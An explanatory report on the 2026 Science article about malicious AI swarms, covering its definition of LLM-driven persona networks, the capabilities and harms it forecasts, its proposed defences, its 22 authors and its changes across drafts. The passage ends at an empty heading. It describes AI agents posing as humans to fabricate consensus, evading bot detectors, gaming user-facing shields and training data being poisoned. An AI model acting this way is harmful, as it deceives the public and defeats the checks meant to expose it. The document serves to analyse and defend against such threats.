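# The authors of the 2026 Science article on malicious AI swarms, and how their warning spread

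## The Science article and what it warned of

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, is an article about the use of artificial intelligence to manipulate public opinion. The journal *Science* published it on 22 January 2026, in volume 391, pages 354 to 357. Its 22 authors include the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the Taiwanese official Audrey Tang and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. They warn that a single operator could run thousands of invented people online to make an opinion look far more popular than it is. They call such a set of accounts a malicious AI swarm.

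The article appeared in the Policy Forum, the section of *Science* for short pieces on what research means for public policy. According to Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts in *Engaging policy in science writing*, the journal's publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, has told contributors that they may express opinions as long as they acknowledge other views. Editors revise these pieces and often send them to outside reviewers. A Policy Forum need not report new data, and this one contains no new experiment. The authors use existing research, citing 15 works, to warn of a threat that they expect to grow.

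Ruhl and colleagues read all 220 Policy Forum articles from 2011 to 2015. They rated about 27% as highly engaged with policy, meaning they made a specific proposal and said who should carry it out and how. On average, more than a third of the references in those articles were to legal and policy sources. The swarm article makes many proposals, but it assigns most of them to "platforms", "policy-makers" or "governments" in general, and none of its 15 references is a statute, a government report or a law-journal article. The article is more specific about how a swarm would work than about who would have to pass which rule.

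### From copy-paste bots to swarms

The older tool is the botnet, a group of fake accounts under one controller. The accounts repeat the same messages on a schedule and like or repost one another so that a platform's ranking system will treat the messages as popular. Botnets are fairly easy to catch because detectors look for accounts whose activity is too alike to be independent. Operations with human staff are slow and expensive. The authors give the example of the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

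A swarm replaces the scripts and much of the staff with agents: programs built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, that can plan steps and carry them out. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

1. The agents keep lasting identities and remember what has happened to them.
2. They work towards common objectives while varying what they write and how they write it.
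3. They adjust in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's replies.
4. They need very little human supervision.
5. They can operate on more than one platform.

Most of what people call "AI bots" fails at least one of these conditions. Schroeder and his co-author Jonas Kunst returned to the definition in October 2026, with a new group of colleagues, in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper on risks in Africa (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026). They do not count a large volume of AI-written political content as a swarm, or a set of fake accounts that reposts central messages on a schedule. People who use AI to manage many accounts may be running an influence operation, but that does not make it a swarm.

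The same paper describes four levels of AI use. At the first, people use a model to write or translate messages. At the second, an AI system writes posts for distinct fictitious people, called personas, but humans still largely direct them. At the third, the AI agents themselves change messages and targets in response to engagement. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. By these criteria, a swarm begins at about the third level. The paper reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are yet running influence operations at scale.

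### Five capabilities

The authors first distinguish a swarm from a botnet by how it coordinates. In a conventional operation, orders come from the centre. In a swarm, each agent could adapt to its own surroundings and synchronise with a central node only from time to time, so that one adversary could update the story across thousands of personas at once. The authors also imagine agents forming loose "societies" with their own norms and division of labour. Investigators would then have no chain of commands to trace, and the operator might lose control, since such a group could suddenly start behaving in ways its builder had tried to rule out.

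The next capability is infiltration. Software can already map who is connected to whom on a social network, and which beliefs and topics hold a community together. An operator with such a map could place personas where they would have the most influence and tailor each one's appeals to its audience, winning followers before promoting any message.

Once the personas are in place, they avoid detection by mimicking real users, with photorealistic profile pictures, the right slang and irregular posting times. This removes the synchrony that older detectors flag.

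A swarm might also optimise itself. Companies have long used A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a page to similar groups and keep the one that does better. With enough feedback, a swarm might run millions of very small tests like this, using likes, cues from the recommendation system or the text of people's replies, and spread the winning wording far faster than a human team could.

The last capability is permanent presence. Agents can stay in a community for years at little cost, while a human-run campaign winds down after the election. The authors think their presence could slowly change a group's language, symbols and sense of identity, as well as its views on particular issues.

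Some of these capabilities have stronger evidence than others. The authors can cite direct results for persuasive and human-sounding text. People rated some AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones, and conversations with an LLM shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings. Nobody had observed a swarm tuning itself through millions of tests on a live platform, and the authors use "may" and "could" when they describe that capability.

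### Synthetic consensus

All five capabilities help create synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement made by many accounts that one operator controls. In *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, its press release on the article, the Max Planck Society called this the main danger.

A hypothetical town forum has 200 accounts arguing about whether a new bypass will reduce traffic in the centre. One operator runs 60 of the accounts, and the other 140 belong to real residents. Among the residents, 42 think the bypass will work and 98 think it won't, so true support is 30%. The operator's accounts all say it will work, so a poll of the forum shows 51% support, with 102 in favour and 98 against.

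The effect on someone who only reads the forum could be much larger, because most real members rarely post. Suppose that in a given week one resident in seven writes about the bypass, 6 in support and 14 against, and that all 60 of the operator's accounts also write in support. The reader sees what appear to be 66 supporters and 14 opponents, and infers that more than four in five people support it.

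A botnet could produce the same count, but readers could tell that 60 copies of one message were fake. A swarm could invent a shopkeeper worried about deliveries, a cyclist who hates the fumes and a former opponent who was persuaded last month. Half of the personas might pose as supporters of one party and half as supporters of its rival, so that people from both parties seem to agree. The reader then mistakes what one operator wants for the judgement of 60 separate people.

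The authors connect this to the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many people's judgements can beat an expert's. It works only when the judgements are independent, because then the errors tend to cancel. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst write in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that independence collapses when "one operator can speak through thousands of masks". Suppose the bypass would in fact take 1,000 cars a day out of the centre, and the residents' guesses, some too high and some too low, average 1,000. If the operator's accounts give varied guesses that average 1,500, the forum's average becomes (140 × 1,000 + 60 × 1,500) / 200 = 1,150. Adding residents would dilute this error, but more of the operator's accounts would make it worse.

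The argument also assumes that people change their minds when they see a majority. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (April 2026) offers some support. The experiment tracked participants' opinions and confidence as they interacted with several AI agents. On factual questions, an apparent majority among the agents produced the fastest and largest changes of opinion. The shift was roughly 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations larger than when agreement spread gradually, a medium to large effect. Participants relied less on such social cues on questions of preference. If that also holds on the forum, the operator would do better with "the bypass will cut traffic" than with "you should want a bypass". But the participants were responding to AI agents, and neighbours on a forum might have more or less influence.

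### Other harms

The authors list synthetic consensus first among several harms. Swarms could also feed different communities different versions of events, making agreement between them harder. They could harass a journalist or politician with thousands of tailored messages that look spontaneous, until the target withdraws from public life. The authors expect trust to suffer even when a campaign fails or is exposed. People who suspect that much of what they read is fake may retreat into private groups, and some will accuse real users of being bots. Platforms and readers might then rely on follower counts and verification badges, which would favor celebrities over everyone else. Swarms could also interfere with elections directly, for example by discouraging particular voters from turning out. In the most extreme case, sustained doubt about courts or electoral commissions could make it acceptable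 to postpone an election.

One harm on the list, "LLM grooming", reaches people through AI systems. An operator floods the web with fabricated text so that crawlers gathering training data for language models will pick it up. A model trained on that data can then learn the false story. The authors believe this has begun. They point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of domains. The sites are awkward to use and draw few human visitors, which suggests they are meant for crawlers.

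Falsehoods can also reach chatbots faster than through retraining. In November 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations reported in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated claims from a Russia-linked fake video. The video was less than two weeks old, so retraining is an unlikely explanation.

### The proposed remedies

The authors want to make swarms expensive to run and easier to discover, but they do not expect to stop them altogether. They point out a weakness in nearly every measure they propose.

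The first measure is continuous detection, in which platforms would scan live traffic for patterns of coordination that are statistically unlikely among independent people, and outsiders would audit the results. The system would check whether accounts are independent, not whether their posts are true, so no one would need to be appointed arbiter of truth. Attackers could respond by training swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements, which tend to come in sudden bursts.

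Simulation is meant to keep detectors ahead of the swarms. Researchers would build an artificial social network, fill it with AI agents, release a test swarm and see which defences fail. Marcus and colleagues compare this to a fire drill.

The authors suggest giving ordinary users optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let people hide them or move them down the feed. A swarm could game these as well, by reporting its opponents as fake and vouching for its own posts.

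They also want stronger proof that an account belongs to a person. But dissidents and whistleblowers need anonymity, millions of people have no identity documents, and criminals can hijack a verified account. The authors therefore propose "verified-yet-anonymous" posting, which Marcus and colleagues describe as a digital stamp that shows you are a unique human without revealing which one. In the forum above, the operator would need 60 such stamps, and so 60 real people.

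Platforms earn revenue from engagement, including engagement from fake accounts, so the authors doubt that companies will act unprompted. They also propose that swarm content should earn nothing, that ranking and revenue-sharing should discount fake engagement, and that platforms should publish audited figures for bot traffic. Advertising markets and app stores could drop platforms that refuse.

The AI Influence Observatory would coordinate much of this. It would be a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and multilateral institutions that agrees on standards of evidence and publishes verified incident reports, which regulators could act on under their own laws.

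The authors also consider using openly labelled "defensive" AI agents to respond to a campaign once someone has verified it, but a government could use the same agents against its critics. They call this perhaps the most perilous of the countermeasures and would allow it only under independent oversight.

### What the authors concede

Schroeder and colleagues describe their pathways of harm as "conditional claims that may materialize", especially where platforms reward coordinated messaging and put engagement ahead of authenticity. They write that the impact of swarms is "not predetermined" and name factors that could limit the harm: readers have grown more sceptical of unverified content, some users are moving to smaller communities, and mass disengagement would hurt platforms enough to give them a reason to step in. They also warn that politicians who benefit from manipulation may not want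 to restrain it, and that a badly drafted law could be used against particular platforms.

The opening paragraph is much firmer than this. The authors write, without a "could" or a "may", that these systems can coordinate on their own and fabricate consensus, and that "they threaten democracy". A reader who stopped there would believe that swarms were already at work. A week later, the University of British Columbia (UBC), where co-author Kevin Leyton-Brown works, stated more plainly in *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) that full-scale swarms "remain theoretical".

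### Main events, May 2025 to May 2026

- May 2025: the authors posted a preprint, a public version that precedes journal publication.
- 22 January 2026: *Science* published the article, and the magazine WIRED ran an interview under the title *AI-Powered Disinformation Swarms Are Coming for Democracy*.
- Soon afterwards: Marcus and colleagues published their essay on Marcus's Substack newsletter.
- 29 January 2026: UBC issued its press release.
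- 7 February 2026: the website Future Timeline, in *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), reposted the UBC text.
- 6 May 2026: a blog on ethics, psychology and health care reposted the abstract of Schroeder's *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*.

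## The 22 authors: institutions, fields and interests

The 22 authors work at 21 institutions in eight countries. Most are academics in psychology, computing or the study of social networks, but Ressa runs a news site and Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador. The table lists each author's affiliation as printed in the *Science* article, their main field and their work closest to the subject of swarms.

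| Author | Affiliation as printed | Country | Field | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Thilo Schroeder | Department of Sustainable Communication Technologies, SINTEF Digital | Norway | Computational social science | Spread of the 5G conspiracy theory |
| Meeyoung Cha | Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy | Germany | Computational social science | COVID-19 misinformation |
| Andrea Baronchelli | Department of Mathematics, City St George's University of London | UK | Complexity science | How groups of people and AI agents form conventions |
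| Nick Bostrom | Macrostrategy Research Initiative | UK | Philosophy | Risks from advanced AI |
| Nicholas A. Christakis | Human Nature Lab, Yale University | US | Sociology and medicine | Social contagion; bots in human groups |
| David Garcia | Department of Politics and Public Administration, University of Konstanz | Germany | Computational social science | Emotion and polarisation online |
| Amit Goldenberg | Harvard Business School, Harvard University | US | Psychology | Emotions in groups |
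| Yara Kyrychenko | Department of Psychology, University of Cambridge | UK | Psychology | Group identity on Ukrainian social media |
| Kevin Leyton-Brown | Department of Computer Science, University of British Columbia | Canada | AI and game theory | Systems of many interacting agents |
| Nina Lutz | Department of Human Centered Design and Engineering, University of Washington | US | Human-computer interaction | Online misinformation |
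| Gary Marcus | Department of Psychology, New York University | US | Cognitive science | Limits of language models; AI policy |
| Filippo Menczer | Observatory on Social Media and Luddy School of Informatics, Computing, and Engineering, Indiana University | US | Informatics | Detection of bots and coordinated accounts |
| Gordon Pennycook | Department of Psychology, Cornell University | US | Psychology | Why people believe false news |
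| David G. Rand | Departments of Information Science, Marketing, and Psychology, Cornell University | US | Cognitive science | Sharing of false news; persuasion by chatbots |
| Maria Ressa | Rappler; School of International and Public Affairs, Columbia University | Philippines; US | Journalism | Investigations of disinformation networks |
| Frank Schweitzer | Department of Management, Technology, and Economics, ETH Zürich | Switzerland | Physics of complex systems | Models of collective behaviour |
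| Dawn Song | Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, University of California, Berkeley | US | Computer security | Security of AI systems |
| Christopher Summerfield | Department of Experimental Psychology, University of Oxford | UK | Cognitive neuroscience | Persuasion by chatbots; AI and democracy |
| Audrey Tang | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Taiwan | Digital government | Online public consultation |
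| Jay J. Van Bavel | Department of Psychology, New York University; Department of Strategy and Management, Norwegian School of Economics | US; Norway | Social psychology | Group identity and moral emotion online |
| Sander van der Linden | Department of Psychology, University of Cambridge | UK | Social psychology | Teaching people to resist misinformation |
| Jonas R. Kunst | Department of Communication and Culture, BI Norwegian Business School | Norway | Psychology and communication | Group conflict and conspiracy beliefs |

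### Countries, fields and author order

Nine authors have their first affiliation in the United States, five in the United Kingdom, two in Germany, two in Norway, and one each in Canada, the Philippines, Switzerland and Taiwan. Ressa's second affiliation is in the United States and Van Bavel's is in Norway.

Nine of the authors are psychologists or cognitive scientists. Seven work in computing or computational social science, which uses large datasets and simulations to study how people behave. Baronchelli and Schweitzer came to the study of groups from physics, and Christakis came to it from medicine. The other three are a philosopher, a journalist and a government official. Some authors fit more than one field (Menczer could as easily be called a network scientist), but psychology is the largest group on any count.

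Six of the 22 authors are at the five universities the Guardian named in its report: Song at Berkeley, Goldenberg at Harvard, Summerfield at Oxford, Kyrychenko and van der Linden at Cambridge, and Christakis at Yale. Cornell and New York University have two authors each, as many as Cambridge. Both lead authors work in Oslo, Schroeder at the research institute SINTEF and Kunst at BI Norwegian Business School.

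In many sciences, the first author did most of the work and the last author led the project. According to a note at the end of the article, Schroeder, who is first, and Kunst, who is last, contributed equally. The names from third to second-to-last are in alphabetical order, so Marcus's eleventh place and Ressa's fifteenth do not indicate how much either of them did. Cha is second, outside the alphabetical order, and the note gives no reason. The printed article does not list who wrote which part.

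### Whether the group was a consortium

The word "consortium" comes from the *Guardian*. It usually means a formal association, often with a shared budget or a founding agreement. The *Science* article does not use the word, and its acknowledgements mention no joint organisation or shared grant.

The authors' institutions did not use it in their announcements either. BI Norwegian Business School, in *AI swarms threaten democracy* (2026), described an "international team of co-authors" led by Schroeder and Kunst. The computer science department at the University of British Columbia, in *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), referred to "researchers" and "co-authors", while City St George's and the Max Planck Society used "the authors". The German technology site heise online, in *AI swarm attacks*, used "international research team".

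Two institutions described the group inaccurately. BI listed Ressa and "17 other academics" alongside the group's two leaders, but there were 19 other authors. City St George's referred to "twenty further academic institutions". There were twenty other institutions, but one is a news site and another is a foreign ministry.

Later work by the lead authors also suggests that the group came together for one article. The October 2026 paper on Africa by Schroeder and colleagues has 15 authors, of whom only Schroeder and Kunst were among the 22.

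### What the network scientists contribute

Much of the swarm argument depends on how behaviour spreads through groups, which Baronchelli has studied in people and machines. In a 2018 experiment in *Science*, Baronchelli and three colleagues had people in online groups agree on a name for a picture. Once each group had agreed, the researchers added a committed minority to push a different name. Groups tended to switch when that minority reached about a quarter of the members.

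In the imaginary forum from the previous section, the operator's 60 accounts made up 30% of the total, which would be enough if the same threshold applied, but it may well not. The players earned money for matching their partner's name, so they gained by switching once enough partners used the new name. A resident gets no such reward for joining the apparent majority on a bypass, and may have to give up a real interest to do so.

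Baronchelli's more recent work used language models instead of people. City St George's quoted Baronchelli as saying that AI agents "can spontaneously develop shared conventions without central control". This is the basis for the article's suggestion that a swarm might form norms its operator never planned.

In a 2024 simulation of a social network, Menczer and colleagues compared several tactics for fake accounts and found that infiltrating a community was the most likely to make low-quality content go viral. Menczer's group has also developed methods for detecting coordinated accounts, the approach behind the article's first proposed defence.

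In a 2017 experiment, Christakis and Hirokazu Shirado put bots into groups of people solving a colouring puzzle in which each player could see only a few neighbours. Bots that occasionally made random moves helped the groups solve it faster. The *Science* article cites this experiment to show that agents acting locally can affect a whole network. That is a fair use of it, although these bots were helping people reach a goal they already had.

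Garcia and Schweitzer use data and models to study collective behaviour, including how emotion builds up in online discussions. Their work is relevant to whether a swarm could start a reaction that real users then continue on their own.

### What the psychologists contribute

The psychologists study how people respond to the messages. Pennycook and Rand are known for research on why people share false news, including the finding that many sharers are not thinking about accuracy at the time. With Thomas Costello, they reported in 2024 that a conversation with a chatbot that argued from evidence reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average.

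The *Science* article cites that experiment twice, once to show that language models can shift deep-seated beliefs and once to support openly labelled defensive AI. It fits the second purpose better, because a language model's success in correcting false beliefs with facts in a long conversation does not guarantee that a crowd of fake neighbours could persuade people of falsehoods in short posts.

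Van der Linden specialises in "prebunking", showing people how a manipulation technique works before they encounter it. The article recommends this as one of its remedies. Van Bavel, Kyrychenko and Goldenberg study group identity and emotion, which help explain why a message might persuade readers more if it seems to come from someone on their own side than from a stranger. Kunst, the joint lead author, also has a background in this research.

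### What the computer scientists contribute

Song works on computer security, where researchers assume that attackers will study any defence and look for a way round it. Leyton-Brown applies game theory to systems of many agents that react to one another. Both approaches suit the article, which treats detection as an arms race.

Cha's research on COVID-19 misinformation followed false claims across borders. Schroeder spent much of a doctorate, and later research, studying the theory that linked 5G mobile networks to harm. SINTEF quoted Schroeder's term for such cases, "digital forest fire", meaning disinformation that spreads fast online and has real-world consequences. These cases show that false stories can travel far and do damage without AI agents, but not how much worse AI swarms would make the problem.

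Summerfield, a neuroscientist who also works on AI, has helped run large experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. Lutz studies how misinformation spreads online and how people encounter it, which is closely related to the article's discussion of personas that pass as ordinary users.

### Marcus, Bostrom and Tang

Marcus is a cognitive scientist who sold a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, to Uber in 2016 and has since become one of the best-known critics of large language models. He has argued for years that they are unreliable and that making them bigger will not fix this. That criticism is compatible with warning about their power, because propaganda does not have to be accurate, and a model that writes fluently but makes things up could still serve a propagandist well.

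Bostrom is the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that machines could come to surpass humans and escape their control. He founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. His best-known work concerns much larger dangers than fake accounts, and he has no record of misinformation experiments comparable to those of the psychologists. His co-authorship connects the article to the wider debate about AI risk but adds little to the evidence on whether a swarm could shift an election.

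Tang, a programmer, was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs and promoted online tools that help large groups of citizens find points of agreement. The accepted manuscript, which Schroeder and colleagues posted online, lists Tang as "Cyber Ambassador Taiwan", while the printed version lists only the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Tang is the only author who has run a national government's digital policy. Taiwan has long been a target of Chinese influence operations, so its government also has a political interest in getting other countries to take the problem seriously.

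### Maria Ressa

Ressa has reported on influence operations and been a target of them. She was born in the Philippines, grew up in New Jersey and returned to Manila in 1986 after studying at Princeton. According to *Maria Ressa*, a biography from Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs, she ran CNN's bureaus in Manila and Jakarta. She then managed about a thousand journalists at the broadcaster ABS-CBN before co-founding the news site Rappler.

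Rappler began on Facebook, and Ressa at first believed social media would do good. "I drank the Kool-Aid," she told The Intercept (2021). Rodrigo Duterte became president in 2016 and began a violent campaign against drugs. That year, Ressa took data on his disinformation campaign to Facebook officials in Singapore. By her account, the company did nothing and would not comment for the series Rappler was preparing.

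The two companies still kept working together. Rappler became one of Facebook's two fact-checking partners in the Philippines, and Ressa told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that they were "frenemies". Duterte's government had her arrested several times, and she had to post bail ten times to stay free.

The Nobel committee gave Ressa and the Russian journalist Dmitry Muratov the 2021 Peace Prize for "their efforts to safeguard freedom of expression", as quoted by Columbia News in *Nobel Laureate Maria Ressa to Join SIPA Faculty*. The prize is not evidence for or against her judgement of AI, though readers may easily treat it as support.

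Ressa became a professor of professional practice at Columbia in July 2024. She leads projects there on AI and democracy, and in 2026 the United Nations appointed her to its scientific panel on AI, according to the Los Angeles Press Club in *Maria Ressa*. The UN General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 to assess how AI is changing people's lives, as the United Nations explains in *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

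In December 2026 she testified about her experience of the Duterte years at the International Criminal Court, as Cole (2026) reported in *Nobel Peace Prize winner waves at Duterte as she testifies*. She was the first prosecution witness at his trial for crimes against humanity. Duterte denies the charges. Umil (2026), in *Ressa’s testimony proves a culture of impunity during Duterte presidency*, described testimony about the use of social media against his critics and the families of people killed in the drug war.

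This experience makes Ressa a strong witness on how organised online abuse affects its targets and how slowly a platform may respond. But the 2016 campaigns came before today's language models and relied on people and simpler automation, so we can't judge from them how well AI swarms would work.

### The Nerve and other declared interests

The article discloses that Ressa is chief executive of Rappler and founder of The Nerve, "a data forensics and research consultancy". Data forensics here means tracing who spreads a story online and how their accounts are connected. Rappler has studied disinformation since 2015 and later built a team for this work. One of its investigations led Twitter to remove more than 300 accounts in a network that Rappler linked to the Marcos family.

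The Nerve calls itself "Rappler's data forensics arm" in *Capping off 2025 with new Gen Z report, big team announcement* (2025). Its reports that year covered disinformation around the Southport riot in Britain, but also the habits of young Filipino consumers and the appeal of parenting influencers. One of its tools analyses articles and social media posts, and another uses AI to interview people online. A job notice for Rappler's forensics team, in GIJN's *Rappler*, mentions "brand partners" and "revenue-generating data consultancy services".

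Ressa therefore has a commercial interest related to the subject. The article calls for audits of platforms, better data for outside investigators and an observatory that would draw partly on investigative journalism, any of which could bring more work to a firm like The Nerve. But Ressa had been pressing platforms on the subject for years, and readers can judge the interest from the article's disclosure.

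Leyton-Brown declares interests as a consultant to the language-model developer AI21 Labs, an affiliate of the auction consultancy Auctionomics and an adviser to the trading company OneChronos. Only AI21 has an obvious connection to the subject, and rules on the misuse of language models would more likely cost such a company money than earn it any. The article lists no interests for the other 20 authors.

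A declaration of this kind does not cover professional interests, which may matter more here. The authors ask platforms to give independent researchers access to data, and governments and technology firms to pay for independent measurement of misuse. Many of the 22 do this kind of research. They may be right that it needs more data and money, but they would also benefit from both.

The acknowledgements also disclose that the authors used Grammarly, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude to improve the language of the manuscript.

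### How often the authors cite themselves

The article has 15 references. Six of them print every author's name, and five of those six include at least one of the 22:

- Pennycook and Rand on conversations with a chatbot (reference 6)
- Baronchelli on conventions among AI agents (reference 8)
- Menczer on the manipulation of online communities (reference 9)
- Christakis on bots in human groups (reference 10)
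- Baronchelli on tipping points (reference 14)

The other nine list only the first author and "et al.", but Song co-wrote one of them, the 2024 article on extreme AI risks by Yoshua Bengio and others (reference 1), and Menczer co-wrote another, the paper on detecting coordinated accounts (reference 11). At least seven of the 15 therefore have an author from the group.

This is a high share, but the authors are leading researchers in a fairly small field, and an article on bots and social networks that didn't cite Menczer or Christakis would look strange. Self-citation on this scale doesn't make the claims wrong, and all seven works appeared in journals or conference proceedings where other researchers could examine them.

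The article's references are a weaker outside check than they appear to be, because the studies cited most directly for two of the five claimed capabilities of a swarm, coordination and infiltration, come from members of the group. The best evidence for caution is a study that none of the 22 worked on, which found no detectable effect from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign.

### Who is missing

No author lists a job at a social media platform or large AI laboratory. Platform staff can see login records, device data and payment details that outside researchers usually cannot, so they might know whether swarms are already appearing or whether existing defences stop most of them. They would also have had a reason to understate the problem, and would have found it harder to put their names to the authors' doubts about platforms' incentives.

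The group also has no legal scholar or election administrator, which may help explain why the article is vague about which body should pass which rule.

Prominent sceptics of alarm about misinformation, such as Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, are also missing. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), these three argued that fears about generative AI were overblown. They pointed out that false content was already plentiful and cheap to produce before AI, and that most people see little of it. They argued that low demand limits its influence, so making more of it should change little.

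The 22 authors could answer that a swarm does not need people to go looking for false news, because it puts apparent neighbours into conversations they are already having. The sceptics could reply that those fake neighbours would still have to compete for attention with friends, family and established news outlets. If one of the sceptics had been a co-author, the article might have dealt with that objection directly.

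The article mentions election interference in Brazil, India and Indonesia, but no author lists an institution in any of those countries, or anywhere else in Latin America, Africa or South Asia. The later paper by Schroeder and colleagues has a different set of authors and adds evidence about Africa. They point out that only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide, and that radio was the most common source of news in the 38 African countries covered by one survey.

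A swarm in such a country would reach most people indirectly, if at all. It might persuade journalists and officials online, who would then pass on what they took to be public opinion. By then, the clues that the accounts were fake might have disappeared. Even this second group of authors is mostly European, with one member at an African university, Makerere in Uganda.

### How much the agreement counts as evidence

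The agreement of these 22 people is worth taking seriously for several reasons. Their expertise covers different parts of the argument, so Menczer could have caught a false statement about bot detection, and Pennycook and Rand a false one about persuasion. They staked their reputations on a text that anyone can compare with later events. Some of them also disagree strongly about AI in general. Marcus and Bostrom expect very different things from the technology, so their agreement here suggests that the warning does not depend on either view.

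By the article's own reasoning about independence, the number of authors can overstate its independent support. The 22 signed a single text, and several had worked together before. Anyone who thought the danger exaggerated would probably have declined to sign or never been invited. The article does not say whom the lead authors approached or whether anyone refused.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared opinions reduce the value of a crowd. Suppose that *n* people each estimate the same quantity, that their errors are about the same size, and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. Their average is then as precise as the average of this many independent people:

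effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the 22 authors' errors were uncorrelated, their agreement would count as 22 separate opinions. With a correlation of 0.1 it would count as about 7, and with a correlation of 0.3 it would count as 3. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation among these authors and they gave no separate estimates to average. Still, people who read the same studies and work from the same draft could easily share enough errors for 22 signatures to count as only a handful of separate opinions.

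The authors' agreement is much stronger evidence on questions they have studied directly, such as whether language models can persuade people or whether coordinated accounts can be hard to detect, than on how soon full swarms will appear and how much they will change votes. No one had observed such a swarm, and expertise in its parts helps only to a limited extent with those forecasts. Kunst made a similar distinction in the UBC Computer Science announcement: "We're not predicting outcomes, but the capability curve is clear."

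## How the group and the text changed before publication

The warning had been public for eight months when *Science* published it. Between May 2025 and January 2026, the authors posted four versions on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before a journal publishes them. At first the paper had 21 authors and a more urgent tone, and the authors wanted the United Nations to back the AI Influence Observatory.

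### The four versions

The first version appeared on 18 May 2025, without Ressa as an author. The authors were still checking web pages for the reference list two days earlier, according to its access dates. They posted a second version in June with only small edits.

On 6 October they posted a third version, which added a subtitle about "a new frontier in information warfare" and listed Ressa as an author for the first time. The fourth, posted on 22 January 2026, was the text that *Science* had accepted.

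City St George's, where Baronchelli works, has the early text of the article in its online archive of researchers' papers, mislabelled "accepted version". The catalogue entry lists 22 authors, with Schroeder first, and includes the finished article's abstract. The attached file lists only 21 authors and still describes the Observatory as "UN-backed". Somebody probably uploaded the wrong copy, since the file's name ends in "(1)", which browsers add to a repeat download. A reader who trusts the label would think *Science* had accepted the proposal for UN backing, which the authors had already dropped.

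### How the group came together

Schroeder and Kunst did not explain, in either the article or their essay with Marcus, how they recruited the others. In a 2026 video interview, CXOTalk's *How AI Swarms Weaponize Disinformation*, Schroeder said that they "came together" with many experts to inform policy, but he didn't say who had the idea or who approached whom.

Some of the early advice came from the authors' existing colleagues. In the acknowledgements, Schroeder and the other authors thank Jon Roozenbeek and Asbjørn Følstad for their input, and four more people for discussions that helped develop the work. Roozenbeek is a psychologist who has often worked with van der Linden, and Følstad studies chatbots at SINTEF, Schroeder's institute.

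The early reference list has 58 entries, and at least 21 of them have an author from the group. Menczer co-wrote seven, Christakis five and Baronchelli three. Neither Schroeder nor Kunst appears among the names printed in the list. It is unclear from the list whether the two built the argument from other people's research and then invited those people to join, or whether the specialists added their own papers after joining.

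Some of the authors already knew one another. Pennycook and Rand had worked together on the conspiracy-belief experiment, and Menczer and Pennycook had both co-authored a 2018 article in *Science* on fake news. Kunst had been a Fulbright scholar at Harvard and a postdoctoral fellow at Yale, according to CXOTalk, and each university has one author in the group. Those ties may have led to introductions, but the evidence is weak.

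At least one connection seems to have lasted. Schroeder wrote the October 2026 paper about Africa with colleagues including Wenchao Dong, who works at the same Max Planck institute as Cha.

### Ressa and other changes to the author list

Ressa joined the author list between June and October 2025, and the author notes give no reason. The draft had been online since May, so she could read the whole argument before signing it. She may have advised the group informally before she joined, but there is no published record of her contributing to the original warning. Her authorship is better evidence that an experienced target of online abuse found the argument convincing than that the argument came from her experience.

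Song may also have joined late. The early text lists Song out of alphabetical order, between van der Linden and Kunst. The simplest explanation is that somebody added Song to a finished list, although it could have been a mistake. The printed article lists Song in alphabetical order, between Schweitzer and Summerfield.

The other changes are corrections or updates. Rand's affiliation changed from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Cornell, and Van Bavel added a second affiliation in Norway. The early text listed Tang as "Digital Minister & Cyber Ambassador Taiwan", although Tang had left the digital ministry in May 2024.

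### A more cautious text

Most of the early argument survived, including the five capabilities and nearly all the harms. The most common change was in how certain the authors sounded. The table compares some of their phrases.

| Subject | Early text, 2025 | *Science*, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One adversary with thousands of personas | "can operate" | "could operate" |
| Getting past older detectors | mimicry "lets swarms evade" them | mimicry "helps swarms to evade" them |
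| Millions of small message tests | swarms "can run" them | swarms "may run" them |
| Real users mistaken for bots | "will inevitably be misidentified" | "may be misidentified" |
| What the remedies would achieve | "we can blunt the most destabilizing tactics" | "we may be able to mitigate the most substantial risks" |
| The time left to act | "a fleeting, actionable window" | "an opportunity" |

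The early text also included a deadline. Its authors wrote that "urgent action is needed" before swarms became entrenched, and that continuous detection, simulation and defensive AI had to be working before the technology reached "mass availability". The printed article has no such deadline. Its authors still call the present a "critical juncture", but describe the next few years as a chance to manage the problem.

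The authors also became less sure that some of the consequences would be bad. In the early text, they wrote only that people who moved into private groups were shrinking the public sphere. In print, they grant that such groups can be safer and have better norms. They had also treated a shift of attention towards famous accounts as a loss for democracy, but they now add that a shift towards accountable news outlets could help, depending on how open and varied those outlets were.

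The statement that the harms are conditional and the five-part definition of a swarm are both new. The early text described swarms mainly by contrast, with botnets as megaphones and swarms as "adaptive conversationalists". This vivid contrast gave investigators little to test. They can now check a network of fake accounts against the definition's five conditions.

### Where the text became firmer

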